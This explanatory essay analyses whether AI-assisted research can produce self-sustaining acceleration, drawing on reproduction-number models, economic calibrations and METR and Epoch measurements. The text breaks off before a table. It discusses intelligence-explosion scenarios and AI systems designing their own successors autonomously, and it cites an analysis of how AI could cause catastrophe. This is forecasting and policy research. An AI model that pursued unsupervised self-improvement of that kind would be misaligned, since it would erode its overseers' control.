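# Feedback, faster development cycles and the spread of AI capabilities

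## What is claimed, and the terms it needs

Companies that develop artificial intelligence now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. At Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. If a more capable system makes the research that builds its successors more productive, one gain in capability can bring the next one sooner. This effect is called recursive feedback. A larger claim is that this feedback also shortens the time between a capability's first appearance in one laboratory and its use in other laboratories, in ordinary firms and in the software that connects them. This larger claim rests on five premises.

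1. Better AI makes AI research more productive.
2. This effect outweighs the growing difficulty of research, which tends to use up the easier improvements first.
3. Development cycles get shorter, so that a gain in capability returns sooner as more productive research.
4. Faster development also shortens the lag before people elsewhere use the result.
5. Use elsewhere returns something to the research, such as revenue, data or ideas.

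Each premise can hold without the others. AI tools could double what a researcher gets done in a month, but if the next improvement takes three times the work of the last, progress would still slow down. A laboratory can cut a six-month cycle to four months by planning its training runs better, with no help from AI. Customers can get a new model sooner because their software already connects to the developer's service and they only have to change a setting. A firm can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run) and use it for years without sending its developer any money or data.

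The support for the premises is uneven too. Research productivity has now been estimated directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, puts Anthropic's recent pace of improvement at about 1.9 times its earlier pace and credits most of the speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tentatively conclude that feedback does not currently outrun the growing difficulty of research. They regard the return from outside use as self-evident within a single AI company, which earns more as its models improve and buys more chips with the money, but they find little direct evidence of it for the economy as a whole.

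### The stages of a gain, and the networks it travels

A gain in AI capability spreads in stages, as Claude Mythos Preview illustrates. Training produces a set of parameters, which has no effect until somebody runs it. The developer's own staff then use the model. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about their work with Mythos Preview in March 2026, before it published the model's test results in April. Release opens a model to outsiders, sometimes to everyone and sometimes to a chosen few. Product makers then integrate it by connecting it to their data and testing that nothing else breaks. Use by organisations is a separate stage, because a feature can sit in a product for months before anyone changes how they work.

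Imitation by rivals is listed last, but it can happen earlier, because other developers can start as soon as they learn that something is possible. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of that model's abilities.

The delays at these stages have different causes. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, which used Mythos Preview for cyber defence, the model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities. By Anthropic's account, the bottleneck then moved from finding flaws to patching them, so the benefit came later than the capability. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, for the general point that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the pace of the whole. For example, if research takes six months and adoption takes eighteen, halving the research time shortens the total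 from 24 months to 21, a saving of only one eighth, because adoption still takes eighteen months.

Research can also speed up without any spread of capabilities. The feedback loop is complete once a laboratory's own staff use the new model to develop its successor. A developer that kept its best model private for a year could go through several cycles while outsiders saw nothing, and the lag from training to outside use would grow. Fast research inside a laboratory is therefore poor evidence of fast spread.

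Once a capability does spread, it can travel in four networks, which differ in what passes along their links:

- **Copies of one model.** Every copy runs on the same parameters, so an operator who replaces them can upgrade thousands of copies at once.
- **Developers.** Published methods, staff who change employers, open-weight models and distillation carry improvements between laboratories. The receiving laboratory usually has to do some of the work again.
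- **Customer organisations.** Here access travels by contract and the knowledge of how to use it travels by example and training. Budgets, security reviews and habits set the pace.
- **Software agents that exchange messages.** An agent is an AI system that acts through tools over many steps. One agent can send another a piece of code or a set of instructions, and the recipient can then do something new although its parameters have not changed.

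A capability may cross one of these networks in an hour and take years to cross another, so a single figure for "the speed of spread" would mean little. More copies also don't necessarily produce more ideas. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) observes that AI agents now run as many instances of the same training, and argues that a closed loop of such agents will converge on the same tasks, though he allows that developers may find ways to supply the missing variety. If he is right about the present, a million copies add less to research than a million different researchers would.

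### From Good's argument to "recursive self-improvement"

The idea of feedback is much older than today's AI systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its products could do the same in turn. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

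The philosopher David Chalmers later divided the argument into three steps in *The Singularity* (2010): people will build AI of at least human level, they or their machines will soon extend it beyond the most intelligent human, and further rounds will amplify it to something far greater. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, disinclination or deliberate prevention. The argument depends most on the third step, which is where Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's "unquestionably". Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the loop may run short of some input that AI cannot supply, so a machine can be better than people at designing machines and still make slower and slower progress.

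Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from what he calls a speed explosion, and his example shows why cycle time needs its own premise. Suppose that a machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that this goes on. The first generation takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, and the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four years. After ten generations intelligence stands at 1.1 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 2.6 times the starting level, and just under four years have passed. Now take away the gain in speed. The same ten generations reach the same 2.6, but they take twenty years. How much each cycle adds and how long each cycle lasts are separate quantities, and Chalmers points out that either explosion could in principle happen without the other. (He grants that physics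 would stop the series well short of infinity.)

Good's argument is about machines that design other machines. It doesn't establish how soon a rival laboratory or a hospital could use such machines.

The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but people use the term to mean quite different things. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collects definitions from Good onwards and credits the phrase to a 2007 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. The later paper by Cunningham and eight other economists calls the origin unclear and points to texts by Yudkowsky from 2001 and 2008. Two of those economists describe three rival senses in a note for METR. Some writers, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply the term to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Others use it only for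 feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously.

Whether RSI has already begun depends on the definition. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the policy institute RAND, use the broad definition and find that AI already automates significant parts of AI research. They add that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. RSI is therefore under way by the broad definition but has not started by Anthropic's.

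The technical literature has a similar problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and criticises labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" for covering very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answer to a system that conducts research. It treats each self-improvement loop as a claim that some signal can replace human judgement. It is therefore useful to ask, for any reported case, what signal the system uses to judge whether a change was an improvement.

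Cunningham and colleagues avoid RSI as a technical term and define four narrower ones.

| Term | Meaning in Cunningham and colleagues | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's outputs today return as its inputs tomorrow | How strong the effect is; most technologies have such loops |
| R&D automatability | AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Whether laboratories actually hand over the work |
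| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is sufficient to speed up progress in AI capabilities without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs | How long the acceleration lasts |
| Intelligence explosion | Capabilities go to infinity in finite time | Where physical limits would end it |

Full automation of research and self-sustaining acceleration can each happen without the other. A laboratory might automate all its research and still see progress slow as ideas get harder to find. Progress might also feed on itself while people still do part of the work. Much public argument assumes, as Good did, that automation would bring acceleration.

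### Two measures of capability

Claims about the pace of AI progress need a scale, and two are in common use. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, into a single score for each model. A single benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of its problems, so combining many lets Epoch AI compare models released years apart.

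Points on the index can be converted roughly into training compute, though they have no meaning in everyday units. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that rate, a 16-point gain would take about twelve times the training compute if the algorithms stayed the same.

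The index has the same limits as its benchmarks, most of which contain problems that a program can grade. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy, but a single score does not separate the two. If narrow capabilities improved much faster than broad ones, the index could rise quickly while the models became more useful to most firms only slowly. A reader of the index would then expect AI to have spread further than it had.

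METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert needs. In its simplest form, the calculation fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b). H is the 50% horizon, since the chance is one half when t equals H, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of H, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours. The horizon is not the time for which an agent works, and a 16-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can do everything a person does in two working days.

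Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The horizon rose eightfold between the last two models, doubling every four months. METR put Mythos Preview's horizon only at "at least" 16 hours. It called measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its tasks at the time were long enough.

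The figures also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task suite in January, its estimates for the 14 models it remeasured all shifted, though generally within the earlier margins of error. In November METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving fast on tasks where a program can check the answer, but did worse on work that called for judgement. For example, METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful.

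Multiplying the horizon by the same factor can mean different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the jump between March 2024 and early 2025 somewhat less impressive, because about two thirds of it, on a logarithmic scale, fell within that easier range, but it doesn't weaken the later rise to 12 hours.

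The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a more sweeping criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work than the benchmark implies. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not released comparably detailed figures, so his case does not cover the laboratory with the most striking claims. His case is still a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a firm can safely delegate.

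Even a sound measurement of acceleration does not show what caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new kind of model can raise the pace of progress once without any recursive feedback.

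### Speed compression, lag and capability gap

"Speed compression" appears to have no settled technical use. In plain terms, it means taking less calendar time, either to make a given amount of progress or to get from one stage to another, such as from training to use. A laboratory that makes 12 ECI points of progress in six months instead of twelve has compressed development by a factor of two. If firms start to use a model three months after its release instead of nine, they have compressed adoption, which could happen even in a year with no research progress.

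Comparisons between two developers also need to distinguish the lag, which is the calendar time by which one trails the other, from the capability gap, which is the difference in their capability at one moment. When the pace is steady, the gap equals the lag multiplied by the pace. If a leader advances 12 points a year and a follower is six months behind, the gap is 6 points. If both then speed up to 24 points a year and the lag stays at six months, the gap doubles to 12 points. If the gap stays at 6 points instead, the lag falls to three months. A headline saying that rivals now catch up in half the time could describe this second case, even though the follower is no closer to the leader in capability than before.

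## When feedback sustains its own acceleration

Suppose a laboratory makes an improvement of size 1, and the better system then helps its researchers find a further improvement of 0.6. That improvement leads to one of 0.36, the next to 0.216, and so on. The improvements add up to 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Feedback has more than doubled the original gain, but each round adds less than the one before, so the process fades. If each improvement instead leads to one 1.1 times its size, the tenth round of feedback adds 2.6 and the total grows without limit.

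The reproduction number of the loop is the size of the further gain that one gain produces, after allowing for research getting harder. If it is above 1, acceleration sustains itself. Progress can still be fast below 1, but it will slow unless outside inputs, such as researchers and computing power, keep growing.

### From the Jones model to a condition on the loop

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. They apply it to algorithmic efficiency, written A, which is the inverse of the training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the compute it takes to match the prediction error of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year. In the Jones model the speed of such improvement, written Ȧ, depends on the number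 of researchers L and on the efficiency they have already reached:

Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts, and β sets how quickly good ideas run out. Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If β is 0.5, the elasticity of Ȧ to A is also 0.5. Quadrupling A then doubles the yearly improvement, but that improvement is only half as large relative to the new level of A, so growth would slow in a laboratory with a fixed staff.

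Such a laboratory could accelerate only if the elasticity of Ȧ to A exceeded 1. Economists have found it to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so those industries keep growing steadily only by continually increasing their research effort.

AI adds another path from A back to Ȧ. Greater efficiency raises the capability of the models, written C, and more capable models help to find the next algorithmic improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call this path the core feedback loop. A one per cent change passes through each step of the loop in turn, so the strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is then:

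(elasticity of Ȧ to A) + (elasticity of Ȧ to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.8%. The core loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Adding the direct elasticity gives 0.8, so each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 13%. If a 1% gain in capability instead speeds up algorithmic improvement by 1.4%, the core loop has a strength of 0.7 and the sum is 1.1, so each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7%.

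We can use the same figures to calculate the reproduction number, which is the strength of the core loop divided by the shortfall it has to make up. A direct elasticity of 0.4 leaves a shortfall of 0.6, so the reproduction number is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 for the weaker loop and 0.7 / 0.6 = 1.17 for the stronger one.

If the sum stays at a constant value above 1, A reaches infinity in finite time under the equation, which is an intelligence explosion by Cunningham and colleagues' definition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, attributes this result to the form of the equation. If Ȧ equals A × log A instead of a power of A, A still outgrows every exponential but is finite at every date. Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. Growth to infinity would also require the delay around the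 loop to shrink towards zero. Evidence of acceleration is therefore not enough to establish that an explosion will follow.

### What the available numbers give

To calibrate the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, computing power for experiments and AI systems that do research into a single quantity, research effort. The reproduction number then becomes a product of three factors:

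return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Calculating it this way assumes that progress has been steady. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, according to a 2024 estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort has also tripled each year, because the staff of the leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The return is then ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

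The response of capability to efficiency is taken to be the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index against training compute, about 6.5. The product exceeds 1 only if one more index point raises research effort by more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. The one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would therefore have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has directly measured how research effort responds to capability. The rough estimate of 9% comes from the survey for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic staff reported getting four times as much done with AI. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold uplift spread over the 16 points from that model to Opus 4.8 comes to ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The reproduction number is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, so each gain would lead to a further gain a little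 more than half as large. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, staff would have needed a ten- to twelvefold uplift.

The fourfold uplift is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. It also measures how much faster people do their own tasks, which overstates the speedup of research as a whole because some research time is spent waiting for experiments. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If the true uplift were twofold, the gain would be 4% per point and the reproduction number would be 0.28. The calculation also combines an uplift figure for Mythos Preview with a 16-point increase measured up to Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point is smaller still.

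An average over 16 points can still hide a recent rise. If, for example, the first ten points raised productivity 1.5-fold, the last six must have raised it about 2.7-fold to complete the fourfold gain. That is 16% per point, which is above the threshold. No published data show such a split, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to increase. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

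The return to research is uncertain in both directions. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole development process. The table below keeps growth in research effort at threefold and varies the other inputs.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point | Reproduction number if the true uplift is twofold | Reproduction number if it is fourfold |
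|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, together with the fourfold uplift, puts the loop above 1. That combination is less likely than it looks because research effort has probably also grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that runs AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If such use makes up a tenth of research spending and grows 100-fold in a year while everything else triples, research effort would grow more than fourfold. If efficiency still only tripled, the return to research would fall to 0.76 and the threshold would rise to 20%.

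The figure of 6.5 for capability assumes that better algorithms and more computing power raise capability in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that many algorithmic gains have their full effect only in larger training runs. The loop could therefore weaken over time if computing power were held fixed.

Spending offers an independent way to estimate the same unknown. If a laboratory divides its budget sensibly, the last dollar it spends on each input brings the same benefit, so an input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the share spent on running AI researchers by the value of better AI relative to more AI, which older studies imply is between 0.15 and 0.3 on the index scale. At the top of that range, running AI researchers would have to take about half of all research spending for the response to reach 15%, and at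 the bottom even the entire budget would fall just short. The calculation supports the view that the loop is still below the threshold, but laboratories do not publish the spending share and the studies predate today's models.

### Why fast progress and amplification can come apart

The calibration estimates how strong the loop is at a given moment. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, examines how progress behaves on either side of a closely related condition. His reproduction number for a single developer is χ · a / σ. Here a is the gain in later research productivity from one more unit of capability, if none of that gain were wasted in development. χ is the share of the gain that reaches the successor system, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises. If capability is measured as the logarithm of A, the formula reduces to the strength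 of the core loop divided by the shortfall.

Suppose a is 3, half of the gain gets through and σ is 2. The reproduction number is then 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75. If the laboratory improves its testing so that 80% gets through, the number rises to 1.2, even though the AI system is no more capable. Burtsev calls χ "operational closure" and stresses that it does not measure autonomy. It can be high in a team where people efficiently check every AI contribution, and low in a fully autonomous system if most of its output fails evaluation.

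A laboratory can progress rapidly without amplification, because its underlying research speed cancels out of the formula for the reproduction number. More money and staff let it work through the easy improvements sooner, which speeds up the feedback but also makes further improvements harder sooner. A laboratory with a reproduction number of 0.75 could quadruple its pace by spending more, and the number would stay the same.

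An amplifying laboratory can also look ordinary at first. In Burtsev's model, without delays, a small extra gain grows at about v · σ · (R − 1) per year, where v is the pace of progress and R is the reproduction number. If v · σ is 0.5 per year and R is 1.05, the gain grows 2.5% a year and takes 28 years to double. Any delay before the gain feeds back into research makes this growth even slower. An outsider with a chart of benchmark scores could not tell such a laboratory from one just below the threshold. Epoch AI's evidence that capabilities have accelerated is therefore not enough to determine whether the loop amplifies.

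Amplification can also end, because σ rises as an approach to building AI nears its limits. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current approach, and a growing share of each gain reaches the successor as the AI improves. The reproduction number starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 when capability reaches 0.2, and falls to about 0.74 by the time capability reaches 0.5. A new architecture or training method could raise the limit and start another episode of amplification.

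Such a brief episode can still shorten the timetable substantially in the model. Without feedback, capability takes 96 years to reach four fifths of the limit. In the scenario where the reproduction number peaks at 1.06, it takes 25 years. Much weaker feedback, with a reproduction number that never exceeds about 0.18, still shortens the wait to 74 years. Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanisms and did not estimate them from data, so the years are not forecasts.

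### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

Both models so far treat capability as one quantity. When Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow from broad capability, only narrow capability enters the condition for acceleration. AI could therefore keep getting better at improving training algorithms while its usefulness to a hospital or a law firm grew no faster than before.

The growth rate of broad capability equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the elasticity that links them. If efficiency growth doubles from 100% to 200% a year while the elasticity falls from 0.4 to 0.2, broad capability still grows at 40% a year. The elasticity might fall in this way if better algorithms alone are enough for AI to surpass people at optimisation, while practical work also requires data that the laboratories lack.

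Acceleration would probably go furthest where a program can check the result. Naam lists chess, Go, formal mathematics and parts of programming. In these fields, machines can generate unlimited training data and check answers almost without error, entirely in software. He thinks AI already has "narrow superintelligence" at games and is reaching it in the most formal parts of mathematics, but he does not expect the same judgement to appear automatically in other fields. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) goes further, arguing that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence, contrary to the common assumption that general superintelligence would soon follow.

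However, progress on narrow tasks can also help with other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that is optimizing only for a benchmark score and discovers a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost any kind of work. The case for narrow acceleration therefore depends on how often improvements in checkable tasks are general, and nobody has good data on this.

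Even within AI research, AI is likely to help with some tasks more than others, which produces what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI helps to improve only one. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total from 100 units to 55, which makes training 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5, a further gain of 9%. Total efficiency can never more than double, however much that process improves, because the other still uses 50 units.

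Natural limits have a similar effect. If the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips already reach half the chips' maximum speed, they can become at most twice as fast. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration can hold during a spurt and stop holding once the easy improvements are made. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early boosts in work that takes few resources to check, such as making finished models run more efficiently. Choosing a new architecture, which takes more resources to test, would benefit later.

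### Two arguments that the loop is weak

Naam expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, but he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If his scale matches Burtsev's, the reproduction number is now between 0.1 and 0.2. If the other inputs to Cunningham and colleagues' calibration stay the same, that range corresponds to a true uplift of about 1.3- to 1.6-fold instead of fourfold. These uplift values overlap with the lower part of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, so Naam's estimate is pessimistic but compatible with what users report.

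Part of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. He also cites a chart from Anthropic in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

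These figures are strong evidence that AI cannot yet run a research programme by itself, but weaker evidence about the size of the reproduction number. A model that needs correction every 15 minutes can still double a researcher's output, just as Burtsev's χ can be high while people stay in the process. Naam himself asks for better data and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

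In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI models are becoming central to their own development. He disputes three assumptions behind recursive self-improvement: that the loop is closed, that each generation brings bigger gains than the last, and that the process runs without losing efficiency. He expects friction to make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

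Lambert's first source of friction is that AI can take over only a narrow range of research. An agent can run experiments that lower a model's error on a test set, but a lower error does not always make the model more useful to people. The best researchers, he argues, make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. He recalls the enthusiasm during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, for "AutoML", software that searches automatically for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

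Lambert also doubts that a laboratory could make good use of thousands of agents. Like Salvaggio, he expects copies of one model to produce similar ideas, and a few people have to supervise them all. One researcher can manage three or four agents, perhaps thirty, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Under Amdahl's law, if a fifth of a project has to proceed one step at a time, ten agents can speed it up 3.6 times and a hundred 4.8 times, but no number of agents can speed it up more than five times. Lambert expects managers to keep arguing over who gets the computing power, though he regards this as a smaller obstacle.

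Even if all of these frictions are real, the reproduction number can still be 1 or higher. In Burtsev's formula they reduce χ and a, but the loop still amplifies if what remains is larger than σ. If half of every gain is lost, the potential gain has to be more than twice the rate of hardening. Lambert gives reasons to expect large losses but does not measure them. His prediction of a linear trend also depends on the scale, because algorithmic efficiency that multiplies by the same factor every year appears as a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

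Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, answer the broader worry about bottlenecks with a thought experiment. They imagine a laboratory with the same total computing power as today's leaders but fewer researchers and much less time to think. They argue that anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less algorithmic progress should also expect a laboratory with many fast automated researchers to make much more. This is a good argument against the view that labour hardly matters, but it does not show how large the benefit of automation would be, because halving a research team may slow progress more than doubling it would speed progress up.

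### What full automation would change

The estimates so far concern laboratories in which people still do much of the work. Forethought has studied what would happen once AI does all of it. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) addresses the returns to software research, where "software" includes algorithms, training data and every other source of progress except computing power. Progress accelerates if software doubles in quality more than once each time the total research input doubles.

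Forethought illustrates this with a system that turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of the output. The 2 reinvested units increase the input by 1%. If 400 units of input later produce 40 units of output, growth is still 1%, but if they produce 80, the system reinvests 8 and growth rises to 2%.

Data on past improvements give returns of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, with an outlier of 3.5 for problem-solving programs. The central estimate for AI software is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This estimate is adjusted upward because research makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and downward because computing power for experiments is limited. Forethought also cites a separate review, in which the reasonable range is 0.5 to 2. Forethought concludes that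 the software loop alone has about an even chance of sustaining acceleration, if no human decision or regulation interferes.

This is less at odds with the reproduction number of 0.56 than it seems. In the Jones equation, the return to software research is λ / β, the same quantity that Cunningham and colleagues call the return to research and put at about 1. The difference lies in how much of each efficiency gain returns to research. When AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the whole gain returns to research. Today people do much of the work, and only about half of the gain returns. Both estimates therefore imply that research gets harder at roughly the rate that a full feedback loop could offset. They also put the result after full automation close to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration,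 where modest errors in the data would change the answer.

A loop that stayed below the threshold could still make progress much faster. Tom Davidson of Forethought works out the effect with an online tool and credits the point to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Davidson explains in *Speed-up calculator* that a loop with reproduction number R multiplies the pace by 1 / (1 − R), as the series at the start of this section would suggest. The pace doubles when R is 0.5 and rises fivefold when R is 0.8. It then stays at the new level, provided that computing power continues to grow at its old rate.

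In Davidson's calculation, automation also makes the research workforce grow faster, because a laboratory can use its growing computing power to run more and better AI researchers, while a human workforce grows only through hiring. His quick best guess is that the combined effect would make software improve 3.3 times as fast. He assumes that software and computing power each account for half of AI progress, so total progress would be about 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3, or just over twice as fast. This assumes that computing power keeps growing at the same rate as before, and the total would be lower if data centres expanded more slowly.

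Forethought's other estimates are higher. *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) cites an initial software speed-up by a factor of between 2 and 20, and calls these figures very speculative. The reasoning is that a leading laboratory could go from a few hundred software researchers to the equivalent of millions, though the time needed to run experiments and train models would limit the benefit.

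Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* simulates what happens once AI can replace each researcher with 30 equally able systems that think 30 times as fast. The simulations hold computing power constant, so all the progress comes from software. The first year seems likely to bring more than three years' worth of progress. Ten years' worth is plausible but unlikely, because it would require both high returns and efficiency limits more than ten orders of magnitude away. Thirty years' worth would require enormous efficiency gains or a new paradigm.

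Laboratories will probably hand research over to AI gradually. Tasks that take longer to learn or to check will stay with people for longer. By the time AI takes over the last of them, earlier AI tools will already have found many of the easier improvements. Research would therefore speed up less at that point than a comparison with an all-human laboratory suggests.

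## How the length of a development cycle limits the speed

The reproduction number measures how much each round of feedback returns, but the effect in calendar time also depends on how long a round takes. A laboratory that releases two models a year, each 6 ECI points better than the last, advances 12 points a year. It would advance 18 points a year if it gained 9 points from each six-month cycle, or if it still gained 6 points per cycle but finished a cycle every four months. If it instead kept its original pace and released an intermediate version halfway through each cycle, 3 points better than the previous model, customers would get four models a year but the laboratory would still advance only 12 points.

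According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, better research assistance could shorten some development cycles, widen their scope or make them more efficient without any abrupt rise in general capability. People call all three of these changes "faster".

The doubling time, a common summary figure, depends on both the gain per cycle and the length of the cycle. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines it as the length of a cycle divided by the number of doublings in that cycle. A two-month cycle that doubles capability and a four-month cycle that quadruples it both have a doubling time of two months. A falling doubling time therefore doesn't show that cycles are getting shorter. If successive six-month cycles multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time falls from six months to about three weeks.

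### A gain that comes back late

Burtsev models the delay by following a small lead, ξ, which is the extra capability a laboratory has because of some improvement. The lead shrinks because a laboratory that is further along faces harder research. It grows because better AI makes research more productive, but this takes one cycle time, τ, so the feedback at any moment depends on the lead the laboratory had τ earlier. If h is the hardening rate per year (the product v · σ from the previous section) and R is the reproduction number, the equation is:

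rate of change of ξ(t) = h · [R · ξ(t − τ) − ξ(t)]

With h at 1 a year and no feedback, the lead would fall to 37% of its size within a year. With feedback, a lead that grows at a steady rate λ has to satisfy:

λ + h = h · R · e^(−λτ)

The last factor is the reduction due to the delay, since a growing lead was smaller one cycle ago than it is now. If R is 1.5, h is 1 a year and a cycle takes six months, λ is 0.29 a year and the lead doubles in about 2.4 years. With a cycle of a tenth of a year, about five weeks, it doubles in about 1.6 years. Even with no delay, it would take 1.4 years.

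More research effort raises the pace v and therefore h. The table gives the doubling time of the lead, in years, when R is 1.5.

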